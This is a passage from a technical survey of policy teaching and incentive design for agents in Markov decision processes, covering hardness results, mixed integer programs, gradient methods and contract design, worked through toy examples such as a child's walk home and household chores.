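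With a single target policy, the rewards that make it optimal form one region with flat faces, and a computer can find the nearest point in it efficiently. With several acceptable policies, each has its own such region, and there may be gaps between the regions. Suppose an agent values a forbidden option at 1 and two acceptable options at 0. A bonus of 1.2 on either acceptable option makes the agent choose that option. Averaging these two solutions gives a bonus of 0.6 on each, and the agent still chooses the forbidden option.

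Here the designer could try each option in turn. The problem becomes difficult when one change of reward can serve several states at once. Banihashem and colleagues prove this with a construction that works like a school with clubs. A child starts in one of six classrooms at random, and in each the forbidden action is tempting. Each club admits children from three particular classrooms, and a bonus at the club is enough to attract them all. The designer wants every classroom to have a club with a bonus, using as few bonuses as possible.

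Two bonuses are enough if some pair of clubs covers all six classrooms without overlapping. For an arbitrary number of classrooms, deciding whether such a choice exists is an NP-complete problem called exact cover by three-element sets. The designer can't simply put bonuses everywhere, because at one additional starting point the forbidden action sends the child to a random club, and too many bonuses make that action attractive. If the designer already knows which club each classroom should use, as with a single target policy, no search is needed.

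The proof also shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to approximate the optimal value to within a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. This is true even if the designer ignores performance and cares only about the size of the change.

The hardness depends on how the designer measures cost. A bonus at a club changes one number however many classrooms it serves, so the L2 distance favours shared bonuses. The expected payment counts the bonus each time it is collected, and it equals the reward the agent gives up. If the principal pays for actions and cares only that the agent takes admissible ones, the cheapest acceptable policy is therefore the one the agent likes best. To find it, the principal deletes the forbidden actions, along with any that could lead to a state with no admissible action, and solves the remaining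 MDP. If the parents forbid staying in the park, the child's best remaining walk is to the park and then home, and the expected payment is 0.5. If they forbid going to the park at all, the expected payment is 2.

When the change to the rewards is measured by distance, the problem is also easy if actions do not affect what happens next, because the designer can treat each state separately. The admissible action that the agent already values most requires the smallest change to induce, so minimizing the change does not conflict with performance. For example, suppose an agent values three options at 3, 1 and 0, and only the first is forbidden. Ignoring the margin, inducing the option worth 1 requires a change of 1.41, while inducing the option worth 0 requires 2.12.

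For other cases, Banihashem and colleagues designed a local search. It starts with the best-performing acceptable policy and calculates how much the rewards must change to induce it. It then goes through the states that the policy visits, starting with those where following the policy loses the agent the most reward. In each state, it bans the current action, finds the best remaining policy and keeps that policy if it improves the combined objective. The search ends when no single ban helps. The result is never worse than the starting policy, but it may not be the best possible.

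They tested the search on three small grids with a discount factor of 0.9 and λ = 1. In the first, the agent had to keep away from the edge of a cliff. In the second, it had to avoid a move towards a goal worth 50 and choose between goals worth 10 and 5. In the third, the agent liked walking on grass that the designer wanted to protect. The table gives the objective for three approaches (lower is better). The "least tempting" approach induces the policy that minimizes the largest sacrifice the agent makes in any single action.

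| Grid | Best-performing acceptable policy | Least tempting deviation | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Forbidden goal | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

On the cliff grid, the search kept the policy it started with, which takes the long way round. The least tempting policy there moves back and forth between the starting square and the one below it, so it obeys the prohibition but makes no progress. On the second grid, the search sent the agent to the goal worth 5, because steering it to the goal worth 10 would have required much larger changes to the rewards. On the third, it led the agent to a different goal from the one the best acceptable policy reaches. The agent earned less there, but the designer had to change the rewards less to steer it there.

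## Choosing incentives without an expert

Without an expert to show it what to aim for or rule out, the principal has only its own reward G. It has to find the best policy its budget allows together with the incentives that induce that policy. It can't settle either one first, because how much of the budget the incentives use depends on where the agent goes, and the principal doesn't yet know which policies fit within the budget.

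### The problem and its four candidates

Zhang and Parkes call this problem value-based policy teaching. The principal knows the environment, the agent's rewards R, its own reward G and a spending limit D. It chooses an incentive Δ and a policy π to maximise V_G(start), its own value from the start when the agent follows π. The choice has to satisfy three conditions:

- π is optimal for the agent under R + Δ.
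- The expected payment from the start, when the agent follows π, is at most D.
- Every bonus Δ(s) lies between zero and a cap Δmax.

Apart from the cap, these are the conditions of the linear program for copying an expert. The difference is that π is now unknown.

The child has only four policies, so the parents can check them all.

| At School, go to | In the Park | Lowest expected payment | Value to the parents |
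|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Stay | 0 | −1 |
| Park | Go home | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Road | Stay | 2 | 1 |
| Road | Go home | 2 | 1 |

With a limit of 1, the parents can afford only the two policies that start with the park, and the better of these is the park followed by home. A bonus of slightly more than 2 at Home induces this policy and raises the parents' value from −1 to 0.5, leaving about half the money unspent. Their best value stays at 0.5 for every limit from 0.5 up to 2, and rises to 1 when the limit reaches 2.

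The objective does not subtract the payments, which suits a teacher with a fixed supply of gold stars. Zhang and Parkes show that the problem stays hard if the principal subtracts the payments but still has a limit on them. They left open the case with no limit. That case is easy if the principal can pay for actions, because the payment equals what the agent gives up, so the principal only has to find the policy with the highest value under R + G.

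### Why a fast general method is unlikely

Zhang and Parkes prove that value-based policy teaching is NP-hard by showing that it contains the knapsack problem. In that problem, a hiker has a bag with limited capacity and several items, each with a weight and a value, and wants to pack the most valuable set that fits.

The same problem arises if a child passes three chores in turn on the way home and can do or skip each one. The parents can spend 10.

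| Chore | Cost to the child | Value to the parents | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the car | 6 | 7 | 1.17 |
| Sweep the path | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Water the plants | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Paying for the best bargains first does not always get the parents the most value. They would start with the car, which leaves them 4, too little for either of the other chores, and end up with a value of 7. If they pay for the path and the plants instead, they spend exactly 10 and get a value of 10.

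To write this as an MDP, we need eight states: a start, an end, and two for each chore, one for doing it and one for skipping it. Skipping a chore gives the child and the parents zero reward. Doing it gives the child a negative reward and the parents a positive one. Discounting would shrink the rewards for later chores, so Zhang and Parkes scale them up to compensate. With a discount factor of 0.5, the child reaches the second chore two steps after the start, so the child's reward for sweeping the path is set to −20, which is worth −5 from the start.

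It remains to show that the parents can afford a set of chores exactly when the costs of the chores total at most 10. If the total is at most 10, the parents can offer a bonus for each chore equal to its cost. A child who breaks ties in the parents' favour will then do those chores, and the expected payment is the sum of their costs. Conversely, suppose some incentive within the limit gets the child to do a set of chores. The child would do no chores without an incentive, so by the lower bound on the expected payment, the total cost of the set is also within the limit.

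The best policy within the budget therefore solves the knapsack problem. With n items the MDP has only 2n + 2 states, so a fast method for every case of policy teaching would also solve every knapsack problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove hardness with a different construction, in which a random draw replaces the sequence. In the chores example, the child faces just one of the three chores each day, drawn with equal probability, and the parents have a posted budget of 10, so they face the same choice between the car and the other two chores. The best average value they can get is 10/3. The problem is therefore hard under either measure of cost, even when the agent makes only one decision.

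The problem is hard because the parents must buy each chore whole or not at all. If the limit applied only to average spending, they could vary their offers from day to day, as in the schedule for imitating the sister on a budget. They could pay for the car every day and the path on four days in five, for an average payment of 10 and an average value of 11. A linear program finds such schedules quickly. Even if the limit applies every day, this schedule shows that no single offer within the limit can be worth more than 11.

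NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and the next section covers some that are easier.

### Jumps in the principal's value

The parents would do badly if, instead of comparing policies, they started with some bonus, changed it a little, and kept any change that helped. Small changes in a bonus usually have no effect, and occasionally have a large one. With a bonus of 1.9 at Home, the child stays in the park and the parents' value is −1, the same as with no bonus. With 2.1, the child leaves after one step and the parents' value is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 with a bonus of 3.

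The jump occurs because the agent has a finite number of policies, each optimal in a flat-faced region of reward space. The agent's behaviour and the principal's value stay the same until R + Δ crosses into another region, when the agent switches policy all at once.

Gradient methods follow the slope of an objective uphill. Here the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Subtracting the expected payment makes the problem worse. For a bonus b above 2, the parents' net value is 0.5 − ¼b, so a gradient method keeps lowering the bonus. It reaches the best net value, 0, at b = 2, and the next small cut drops the net value to −1.

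This is a bilevel optimisation problem, since one party's objective depends on the solution to another party's problem. Ben-Porat and colleagues argue that the usual techniques don't apply here, because two arbitrarily close bonus functions can give the principal very different values.

An example in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* shows how a gradient method can go wrong even when it has a slope to follow. A principal wants two agents to go somewhere other than their favourite places. The principal gets 5 if one agent does so and 6 if both do, minus the payments it offers. The first agent needs a payment of 1 to do so, and the second needs 2.

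| Offer to the first agent | Offer to the second agent | Principal's net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

All four pairs of offers are stationary points, where no small change in the offers improves the result. Any increase costs money, and any decrease either loses an agent or is impossible because the offer is already zero. A method that starts with offers of 0.5 and 1.5 attracts neither agent, so it cuts both offers to zero and stops there, even though raising the first offer from 0.5 to 1 would have brought in 5.

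### The mixed integer program

An exact method has to solve for the agent's policy as well as the bonuses. Zhang and Parkes do this with a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For every state s and action a, it has an unknown X(s, a) that equals 1 if the agent takes a in s and 0 otherwise.

The program uses three value functions, all for the same policy. V is the agent's value under R + Δ, V_G is the principal's value under G, and Pay is the discounted sum the principal expects to pay. Each has a matching Q-function, which gives the value of taking a given action first and then following the policy.

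The principal's value in a state is the Q_G of whatever action the agent takes there. We could write this as the sum of X(s, a) × Q_G(s, a) over all actions, but that multiplies two unknowns, which a linear program can't do. The "big-M" device gets round this with a large constant M and two inequalities for each action:

Q_G(s, a) − M(1 − X(s, a)) ≤ V_G(s) ≤ Q_G(s, a) + M(1 − X(s, a))

The two inequalities force V_G(s) to equal Q_G(s, a) only for the action the agent takes. For that action, X(s, a) is 1 and the terms with M vanish. For every other action, X(s, a) is 0, and M is so large that any possible V_G(s) satisfies both inequalities.

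The whole program uses this device three times, with a separate constant each time.

| Part of the program | Formula |
|---|---|
| Objective | Maximise V_G(start) |
| Agent's Q | Q(s, a) = R(s) + Δ(s) + γ × (the expected V of the next state) |
| Agent takes a best action | V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) and V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(1 − X(s, a)) |
| Principal's Q | Q_G(s, a) = G(s) + γ × (the expected V_G of the next state) |
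| Principal's value follows the agent | V_G(s) is within M_G(1 − X(s, a)) of Q_G(s, a) |
| Payment's Q | Q_Pay(s, a) = Δ(s) + γ × (the expected Pay of the next state) |
| Payments follow the agent | Pay(s) is within M_Pay(1 − X(s, a)) of Q_Pay(s, a) |
| Spending limit | Pay(start) ≤ D |
| Limits on bonuses | 0 ≤ Δ(s) ≤ Δmax |
| One action per state | The X(s, a) in each state are 0 or 1 and add up to 1 |
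| Margin | V(s) − Q(s, a) ≥ ε(1 − X(s, a)) |

The agent's value must be at least as high as every Q. Since it also equals the Q of the chosen action, that action must be one of the agent's best. The other two value functions, for the principal and the payments, don't have this condition because they depend on what the agent does, even if that isn't best for the principal.

In the school example with a limit of 1 and a margin of 0.01, the program sets X to 1 for going to the park from School and for going home from the Park. The parents' value is 0.5. The margin in this program is a difference between Q values, so the smallest bonus at Home that satisfies it is 2.04. But the objective doesn't favor smaller bonuses, so the solver may equally well return a bonus of 4, which uses up the whole limit. Parents who want to spend less can take the policy from this program and then run the linear program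 for a known target to find the cheapest bonuses.

The margin can also rule out good solutions. In one example in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, the agent can take either of two routes past the same rewards, and the principal would be happy with either. The principal can place a bonus only on a square that both routes cross, so no bonus can make the agent prefer one route to the other. A program that requires a margin therefore has no solution.

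### Why the constants matter

The constants must be large enough to switch a constraint off. Zhang and Parkes set M to the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent could have. If no single bonus can exceed 4, the child's value is at most (2 + 4)/(1 − 0.5) = 12, from staying forever in a place with the highest reward and the highest bonus. It is at least −1/(1 − 0.5) = −2, so M is 14. The same reasoning gives 10 for M_G and 8 for M_Pay.

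Larger constants would still be correct, but they would slow the solver. Solvers for mixed integer programs usually begin by letting the switches take fractional values. This turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, whose solution gives an upper bound on what the principal can achieve. The solver then picks a switch, sets it to 1 in one branch and 0 in another, and computes a new upper bound for each. It drops any branch whose upper bound is no higher than the value of the best feasible policy it has found so far.

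Fractional switches leave the constraints partly off. If the child's choices at School and in the Park are both split evenly, each of the parents' constraints there has a slack of ½·10 = 5. The parents' value at School can then be as high as 6 without any bonuses, although no real policy is worth more than 1 to them. Because this upper bound is so high, the solver can't rule anything out until it has settled more of the switches. The slack is proportional to the constants, so Zhang and Parkes made them as small as they could.

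### How large a problem computers can handle

Zhang and Parkes tested the program on random versions of the walk home, with a discount factor of 0.7 and a margin of 0.01. The child could move in four directions or stay put. Some versions gave every stretch of road the same reward, some varied the reward along the road, and some drew the reward of every square at random. On a Pentium IV computer, the program took about 20 seconds with 16 states and four to seven minutes with 20 states.

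The running time appeared to grow exponentially, roughly doubling with each extra state. This is much better than checking every policy, since each extra state multiplies the number of policies by five, and 20 states already allow about 95 trillion. But if the doubling continued, the same computer would need about four days for 30 states and about eleven years for 40.

Both computers and solvers have improved since then. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) found that mixed integer programs could be solved about 1,000 times faster in 2020 than in 2001. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 20 and better algorithms for about 50. If the solving time doubles with every added state, a speed-up of 1,000 allows only about ten more states in the same time. That may be too pessimistic, because speed-ups vary widely between problems.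 Koch and colleagues point out that modern solvers need only seconds for many problems that the old ones could not solve.

*Robust Reward Design* reports results for larger grids, with 36 and 100 states, solved on a laptop. A defender of a computer network places rewards on decoys to draw an attacker away from the real targets. Unlike the 2008 program, this one uses state-action frequencies, so the principal's value is a weighted sum and needs no value function of its own. Integer variables ensure that the agent takes an action only if it is among the agent's best.

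The researchers timed a version that looks for the optimal incentive with the widest margin. It took 10 to 20 rounds of solving, each lasting between 0.2 and 354 seconds on the 36-state grid and between 1.9 and 85 seconds on the 100-state grid. The smaller grid had the slowest rounds, so the number of states predicts difficulty poorly. The number of places that can carry a bonus probably matters more. The defender could place rewards on only two or three squares, whereas Zhang and Parkes let the parents put a bonus on every square.

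### Bilevel methods for larger problems

For problems that exact solvers can't handle, researchers have modified the bilevel problem so that it has a usable gradient. One approach is to smooth the agent's response. In *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024) add to the agent's objective a small reward for randomising. The agent then has a single best policy, which takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where λ sets the size of the added reward.

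Suppose an agent chooses between an option worth 1 to it and an option worth nothing plus a bonus. A perfect planner never takes the second option while the bonus is below 1. With λ = 0.1, the agent takes it 0.7% of the time when the bonus is 0.5, 27% when it is 0.9, and 73% when it is 1.1, so the principal can see that raising the bonus helps. As λ shrinks, the agent behaves more like a perfect planner, but changing the bonus barely affects its choices except very close to the threshold. Some agents do respond smoothly, as the section on agents that choose imperfectly discusses.

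The method in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* adjusts the payments and the agents' policies together. During the search, the policies may fall slightly short of the agents' best responses, and the method gradually closes the gap. A payment changes an agent's value in proportion to how often the agent collects it. The method therefore raises the payment for an action that the current policy takes more often than the agent's best response would. In the school example, if the current policy has the child leave the park but the child would rather stay, the method raises the payment for leaving.

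Both methods are proven to converge to a stationary point, which may be far from the best solution. The second method's results on a grid of 36 squares show how much this matters. Two robots each preferred a goal worth 10 to them, while the principal wanted them to visit goals worth 8. All three runs began with payments of 2 to each robot and differed only in their starting policies.

| Starting policies | Principal's final net value |
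|---|---|
| The robots' best responses to the first payments | 0.07 |
| The policies the principal would like most | 8.94 |
| One robot likely to visit the lesser goals, the other unlikely | 1.75 |

Thoma and colleagues ran into the same problem in a test with four connected rooms. The principal could make squares less attractive and wanted the agent to pass through a marked square on the way to one of two randomly chosen goals. For one goal, a small intervention was enough. For the other, the principal had to block the shortest route completely, because blocking it partway incurred a penalty with no benefit. In one of the nine settings, their method scored 0.91, while two other gradient methods got stuck at 0.58 and 0.59. Their method estimates the gradient from samples of the agent's behaviour, and the noise in those estimates seems to have helped it escape after about 5,000 steps. In seven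 of the nine settings, the three methods scored within 0.2 of one another.

These methods can be applied to problems that a mixed integer program can't handle. Thoma and colleagues also applied theirs to a model economy in which a government sets taxes and households decide how much to work and spend. A household's wealth can take any value in a range, so the states can't be listed as a mixed integer program requires. The households used neural networks to learn how to act. The method raised social welfare by about 25%, but the maximum possible improvement is unknown.

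A principal with a few dozen states should use the mixed integer program because its solution is provably optimal. With many more states, the principal will usually have to run a gradient method from several starting points and keep the best result.

### What an expert's policy is worth here

An expert's policy fixes all the binary variables in advance, so the principal doesn't have to search over their values and only has to solve the linear program. How much this helps depends on whether the principal can afford the incentives needed to induce that policy.

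If it can, and the expert's policy is the best possible under G, the problem is solved, because no other policy could be worth more. If the expert is good but not perfect, the linear program still gives the principal incentives that work, and the policy's value under G is a lower bound on what the principal can achieve. Suppose the parents know a child who washes the car and skips the other chores. They can induce the same behaviour for 6 and get 7, so they can ignore any offer that pays only for the path or only for the plants. A solver can likewise use the bound to drop branches from the start. The robots' results suggest that gradient methods benefit too, since the one good result came from starting with behaviour the principal wanted.

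An expert helps much less when its policy is too expensive for the principal to induce. Zhang and colleagues describe a target as an objective that is positive for the target behaviour and zero for everything else, so the policies the principal can afford all score zero and the objective doesn't rank them.

Parents who also know G can do better, but they hardly need the sister. They can easily find their favourite walk by solving the child's planning problem with G in place of R. If an expert does all three chores, paying the child to copy her would cost 16, so parents with 10 to spend would still have to solve the knapsack problem of which chores to drop. They would learn more from a family with a similar child and budget, whose solution they could probably afford.

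## Cases that can be solved efficiently

A principal who pays for actions can work out every price in advance, because compensating payments depend only on the agent's own rewards. In the child's case, the parents pay 2 for taking the road at School, 1 for leaving the park, and nothing for the other two choices. The cost of a policy is the expected discounted total of these fixed prices. The spending limit makes the best policy hard to find, so the problem becomes much easier if the principal can relax the limit or accept a slightly worse result.

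### No spending limit

Suppose the principal can spend as much as it likes but subtracts the payments from its value. Inducing π costs V*(start) − V^π(start), so the principal's net value is

V_G^π(start) − [V*(start) − V^π(start)] = V_{G+R}^π(start) − V*(start)

The two terms that depend on π combine into one because both parties' rewards come from the same behaviour. The remaining term, V*(start), is constant, so the principal only has to solve an ordinary MDP with the reward G + R, as if one person received both parties' rewards and made all the decisions.

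For the family, G + R is 1 per step in the Park, −1 on the Road and 6 at Home.

| Walk | Value under G + R | Net value to the parents |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the park | 1 | −1 |
| Park, then home | 2 | 0 |
| Road home | 1 | −1 |

The best walk is the park, then home, as the parents found earlier by comparing the three walks. The child still gets 2, the same as without incentives, and the parents keep the whole gain.

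The calculation assumes that one unit of money is worth one unit of G. If it is worth k units, the reward becomes G + kR. When k is above 3, the parents don't pay for anything. When k is between ⅓ and 3, they pay for the park followed by home, and when it is below ⅓, they pay for the road.

A principal with a limit on payments can't always find the best purchase by raising k until the payments fit. This works for parents with 1 to spend, but it fails in the chores example, where the best purchase for 10 is the path and the plants. The car is the best bargain, so the parents would also buy it at any k low enough to make the other two chores worth buying.

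Bonuses on states don't have fixed prices, because everyone who reaches a state collects the same bonus. The case that Zhang and Parkes left open in 2008 uses such bonuses and is NP-hard. We can show this with the example of a school that wants children to attend clubs.

Each visit to a club is worth 3 to the school and nothing to the child. A child starts in a random classroom. Each club has its own classroom, where the child chooses between that club and a playground worth 1 to the child. Other classrooms are shared by two clubs, and there the child chooses among those two clubs and a sports hall worth 2 to the child. The playground and the hall are worth nothing to the school.

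A bonus of 1 at a club attracts the child from the club's own classroom and leaves the school with 2. A bonus of 2 also attracts children from shared classrooms, but leaves the school with 1 per visit. Raising a club's bonus from 1 to 2 therefore loses the school 1 on the club's own classroom and gains it 1 for each shared classroom the club newly attracts. So one optimal plan is to offer the higher bonus at as few clubs as possible while giving every shared classroom at least one such club.

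That is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem of picking the fewest points in a network so that every line touches at least one of them. If the school could pay for actions, it would offer 1 in each club's own classroom and 2 in each shared one, and would not need to search.

### A limit on average spending

If the limit applies to average spending, a linear program finds the best plan. It has the same conditions on visits and spending as the program in the section on demonstrations, but it maximises the principal's own value, Σ G(s)x(s, a), instead of comparing the agent with an expert. Here the x(s, a) are the state-action frequencies. A problem of this form is called a constrained MDP. The table compares the program's solution with the best single policy in the school example.

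| Spending limit | Best single policy | Best average plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a limit of 1, the plan is the same as the schedule for imitating the sister. Raising the limit increases the parents' value by 3 per unit of money until the limit reaches 0.5, and by ⅓ per unit after that. The rates 3 and ⅓ are also the values of k at which the parents changed their minds when they had no limit.

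The principal never has to randomise in more than one state. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive unknowns than constraints, not counting the requirement that the unknowns be nonnegative. This program has one constraint per state, plus the spending limit. Every state the agent visits needs at least one positive unknown, so at most one state can have two. The principal therefore only needs to randomise between two policies that differ in a single state.

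The child has no reason to randomise as the parents wish, so here too the parents must randomise each day's offer themselves. Suppose that every day they instead offer 2 for the road and 1 for leaving the park. The child is then indifferent between all three walks. It might stay in the park every day, which is worth −1 to the parents, or take the road every day, which costs them twice their limit.

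A principal who draws the offers at random spends 2 on some days. Zhang and Parkes limit the expected payment, so when moves can fail, their principal may already spend more than the limit on an unlucky day. A principal who accepts that has little reason to object to drawing its offers at random.

A principal who won't randomise can still get close to the best single policy. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) presents a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, an algorithm that gets as close to the optimum as the user asks, in time polynomial in the problem size and the accuracy required. It handles limits on the expected cost and limits that every possible run must respect. Policy teaching with payments on actions has the form that such an algorithm handles, because compensating payments give each action a fixed cost.

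### Trees and deterministic problems

Ben-Porat and colleagues developed two algorithms for a principal with a posted budget, each for a special type of environment. Both rely on fixed prices for actions.

STAR is for trees, where paths never merge but an action's outcome may be random. It works back from the ends of the branches. For each state, it builds a table of the most the principal can get from there with each budget, where budgets increase in steps of a chosen size. To fill in an entry, STAR tries each action, subtracts its price from the budget and finds the best way to divide the rest among the states that might come next.

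In the version of the chores example with a random draw and a posted budget of 10, the table for the car lists a value of 7 for budgets of 6 or more and 0 for smaller budgets. The tables for the path and the plants each list 5 for budgets of 5 or more and 0 for smaller ones. At the start, STAR compares the ways of dividing 10 among the chores. Giving 6 to the car leaves 4, which is too little for any other chore, so the total is 7. Giving 5 each to the path and the plants yields 10, or 10/3 per day.

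Because STAR rounds amounts of money, it needs a little extra. With a budget of B(1 + α), where α is any small positive number, it does at least as well as the best possible design with a budget of B. Its running time grows in proportion to

|A| × |S| × k × (|S|/α)³

where |A| is the number of actions, |S| the number of states and k the largest number of states that can follow any one state. Halving the extra budget therefore multiplies the time by eight. If the tree involves no chance, the problem is trivial, because the principal can just compare the ends of the branches.

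STAR doesn't work if paths merge, because a state with two predecessors would receive a separate budget from each, and the two budgets might imply different bonuses for the same action. DFAR allows paths to merge, but requires every action to have only one possible result and the process to end after a fixed number of steps. It also works backwards. In each state, it lists the pairs of values that the agent and the principal could get from there, and drops any pair that another pair matches or beats on both values.

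In the chores example, the child passes the car, the path and the plants in that order. If we ignore discounting, the lists are:

| Chores still ahead | Possible values (child, parents) |
|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) |
| Plants | (0, 0), (−5, 5) |
| Path and plants | (0, 0), (−5, 5), (−10, 10) |
| All three | (0, 0), (−5, 5), (−6, 7), (−10, 10), (−11, 12), (−16, 17) |

Without incentives the child gets 0, so a budget of 10 can induce any pair that gives the child at least −10. Of these, (−10, 10) is the best for the parents. DFAR then traces the pair back to the path and the plants, and offers 5 for each.

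The method saves time by merging plans with the same values. In this example, eight sets of chores produce only six pairs of values. With 40 chores that each cost a whole number of units from 1 to 10, there are about a trillion sets but at most 401 different total costs, and DFAR keeps at most one pair for each total cost.

DFAR finds an exact optimum if all rewards are multiples of some number ε. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the process lasts H steps, its running time grows in proportion to

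|S| × |A| × (H/ε) × log(|A|H/ε)

with another factor of H if the agent can return to earlier states. Writing the rewards to one more decimal place makes ε ten times smaller and the time more than ten times longer, so the algorithm doesn't contradict the proof that the problem is NP-hard. For other rewards, DFAR rounds to multiples of ε. It then needs an extra budget of Hε and may fall short of the optimum by Hε. With five steps and ε = 0.01, both amounts are 0.05.

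Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random problems, each with five steps and ten actions per step. Each problem had 100,000 paths, few enough for a computer to check them all. The principal got 2.5 on average without incentives. DFAR's average result was always between its guarantee and the true optimum, and it came closer to the optimum as ε shrank.

For problems without loops, Ben-Porat and colleagues also show how to drop their assumption about ties. The principal adds a tiny bonus to each target action, doubling the bonus with each step back from the end. An agent that departs from the plan then loses more than all the later bonuses could make up.

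### When the principal cannot see the actions

An action has no fixed price if the principal sees only its result. In the effort example from Dütting and colleagues, hard work cost the agent 2, but the principal had to pay 2.5 for it.

*Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends contracts that pay for results to a sequence of choices. The process lasts a fixed number of steps, and each action has a known cost to the agent. The principal pays according to the state the agent reaches next, and can change the payments at every step. The agent plans ahead, so it might accept a loss now to reach a state where later payments are generous.

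Their algorithm starts at the last step and works back. In each state it does the following:

1. For each action, it solves a linear program for the lowest expected payment that makes the action the agent's best choice, taking into account what the agent expects to gain later.
2. It selects the action that gives the principal the highest value after payment.
3. It records both parties' values from this state onward for use in the previous step.

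With 100 states, five actions and ten steps, this requires 5,000 small linear programs, so it takes polynomial time.

The backward method finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the principal makes the best offer for itself at every step, whatever has happened before, which rules out threats. Wu and colleagues call the resulting contract optimal, but *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a principal who commits in advance can do better.

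Their example can be told as a job in two stages. Preparing costs a contractor ¼ and is worth 1 to the client, who can see whether the contractor did it. In the second stage, careful work costs ½ and always succeeds, hasty work costs ⅛ and succeeds half the time, and doing nothing costs nothing and fails. Success is worth 2 to the client, who sees only whether the work succeeded. A payment p for success makes careful work at least as attractive as hasty work if

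p − ½ ≥ ½p − ⅛

so p must be at least ¾. After paying for the effort, the contractor keeps ¼.

| Contract | Payment for preparing | Payment for success | Client's net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best offer at each stage | ¼ | ¾ | 2 |
| Pay for success only if the contractor prepared | 0 | ¾ | 2¼ |

In the better contract, the ¼ that the contractor keeps in the second stage covers the cost of preparing. But if the contractor skips the preparation, the client has to refuse to pay for success, even though paying ¾ would still leave the client with 1¼. The contractor must believe that the client would refuse.

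Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the subgame-perfect solution because it excludes threats that the principal would not want to carry out. That makes sense for a principal who can't bind itself. In policy teaching the principal does commit to its incentives, so the better contract is the right benchmark. Ivanov and colleagues show that when the principal can see the agent's actions, the subgame-perfect solution is also the best the principal can do by committing in advance. Compensating payments leave the agent no surplus that the principal could threaten to take away.

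The better contract depends on how the agent reached the second stage as well as on its current state. Bollini and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately best contract that ignores the past is NP-hard. Their proof also uses vertex cover, and the difficulty is similar to the one with the clubs. A contract that ignores the past has to make the same offer to everyone who reaches a state, so an offer generous enough to attract agents from one place overpays those who would have come anyway.

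A contract that depends on the past can treat these agents differently. A full record of the past would be too long to use, but Bollini and colleagues prove that the principal needs to remember only one number, the value it has promised the agent from now on. Their algorithm divides the possible promises into small steps and works backwards through every combination of state and promise. The resulting contract is worth at least as much to the principal as the optimal contract, but the agent might gain up to ε by departing from it.

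To correct this, the principal pays the agent a fraction 1 − √ε of each original payment, plus a fraction √ε of its own reward. The agent may still depart from the original plan, but because it now shares in the principal's reward, its departures can't reduce the principal's total reward by much. The total loss is at most (H + 1)√ε. With H = 3 steps, ε = 0.0001, and a reward for the principal between 0 and 1 at each step, this bound is 0.04. The whole procedure runs in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε.

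### Larger problems and newer variants

Ivanov and colleagues' method finds the agent's best response to the current contracts, then the principal's best contracts given how the agent responds, and repeats. In a problem with T steps, this reaches the subgame-perfect solution in at most T + 1 rounds, because each round settles at least one more step, starting from the last. Neural networks can replace the exact calculations when there are too many states to list.

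In tests on small random decision trees, the principal came within 1–2% of the optimal value against an agent that responded perfectly. It recommended the best action in only about 90% of states, so its mistakes were probably in states that the agent rarely reached or that had little effect on the value.

A harder test used the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid of 49 squares for 50 steps. Each agent gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. Both do better if each leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish agents take coins of both colours. The principal's objective was to maximise the agents' combined reward at the lowest cost. It matched the result of fully cooperative agents while paying out just over 30% of the combined reward.

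Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch under the same contracts. These agents followed the principal's recommendations in 80–90% of states, and their combined reward stayed close to the earlier result. Paying the agents a fixed share of the combined reward, at the same total cost, worked much less well because it overpaid them in some states and underpaid them in others. On a smaller grid, the principal had to pay extra to keep the agents following its recommendations.

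Some newer work restricts the contracts or the setting. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) considers only contracts that pay each agent a share of the reward it produces, and uses a gradient method to learn fair shares. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (2026) considers a single task in which information arrives along the way but the reward comes only at the end.

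Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that everyone knows how the environment works. Wu and colleagues study a principal who knows the agent's costs but has to learn what the agent's actions lead to. Under some technical conditions, the principal's total loss over T repetitions grows roughly with √T, so the average loss per repetition shrinks towards zero. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies the case where both parties learn while the principal pays for actions, and proves a similar result for their combined welfare.

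In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, the principal learns what the agent believes about the environment. It can learn this only from the agent's choices, because the true probabilities determine what follows each action, whatever the agent believes. In simulations with five states and three actions, the principal started with about 300 candidate beliefs and updated their probabilities over 200 episodes. When each episode had three steps and the agent's actual belief was among the candidates, the principal identified it. With one step per episode, it sometimes failed because it rarely or never saw the agent act in some states. The method has no proven guarantee yet, and the paper reports that even small errors about the agent's beliefs could greatly reduce the principal's payoff.

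## Incentives for an agent that is still learning

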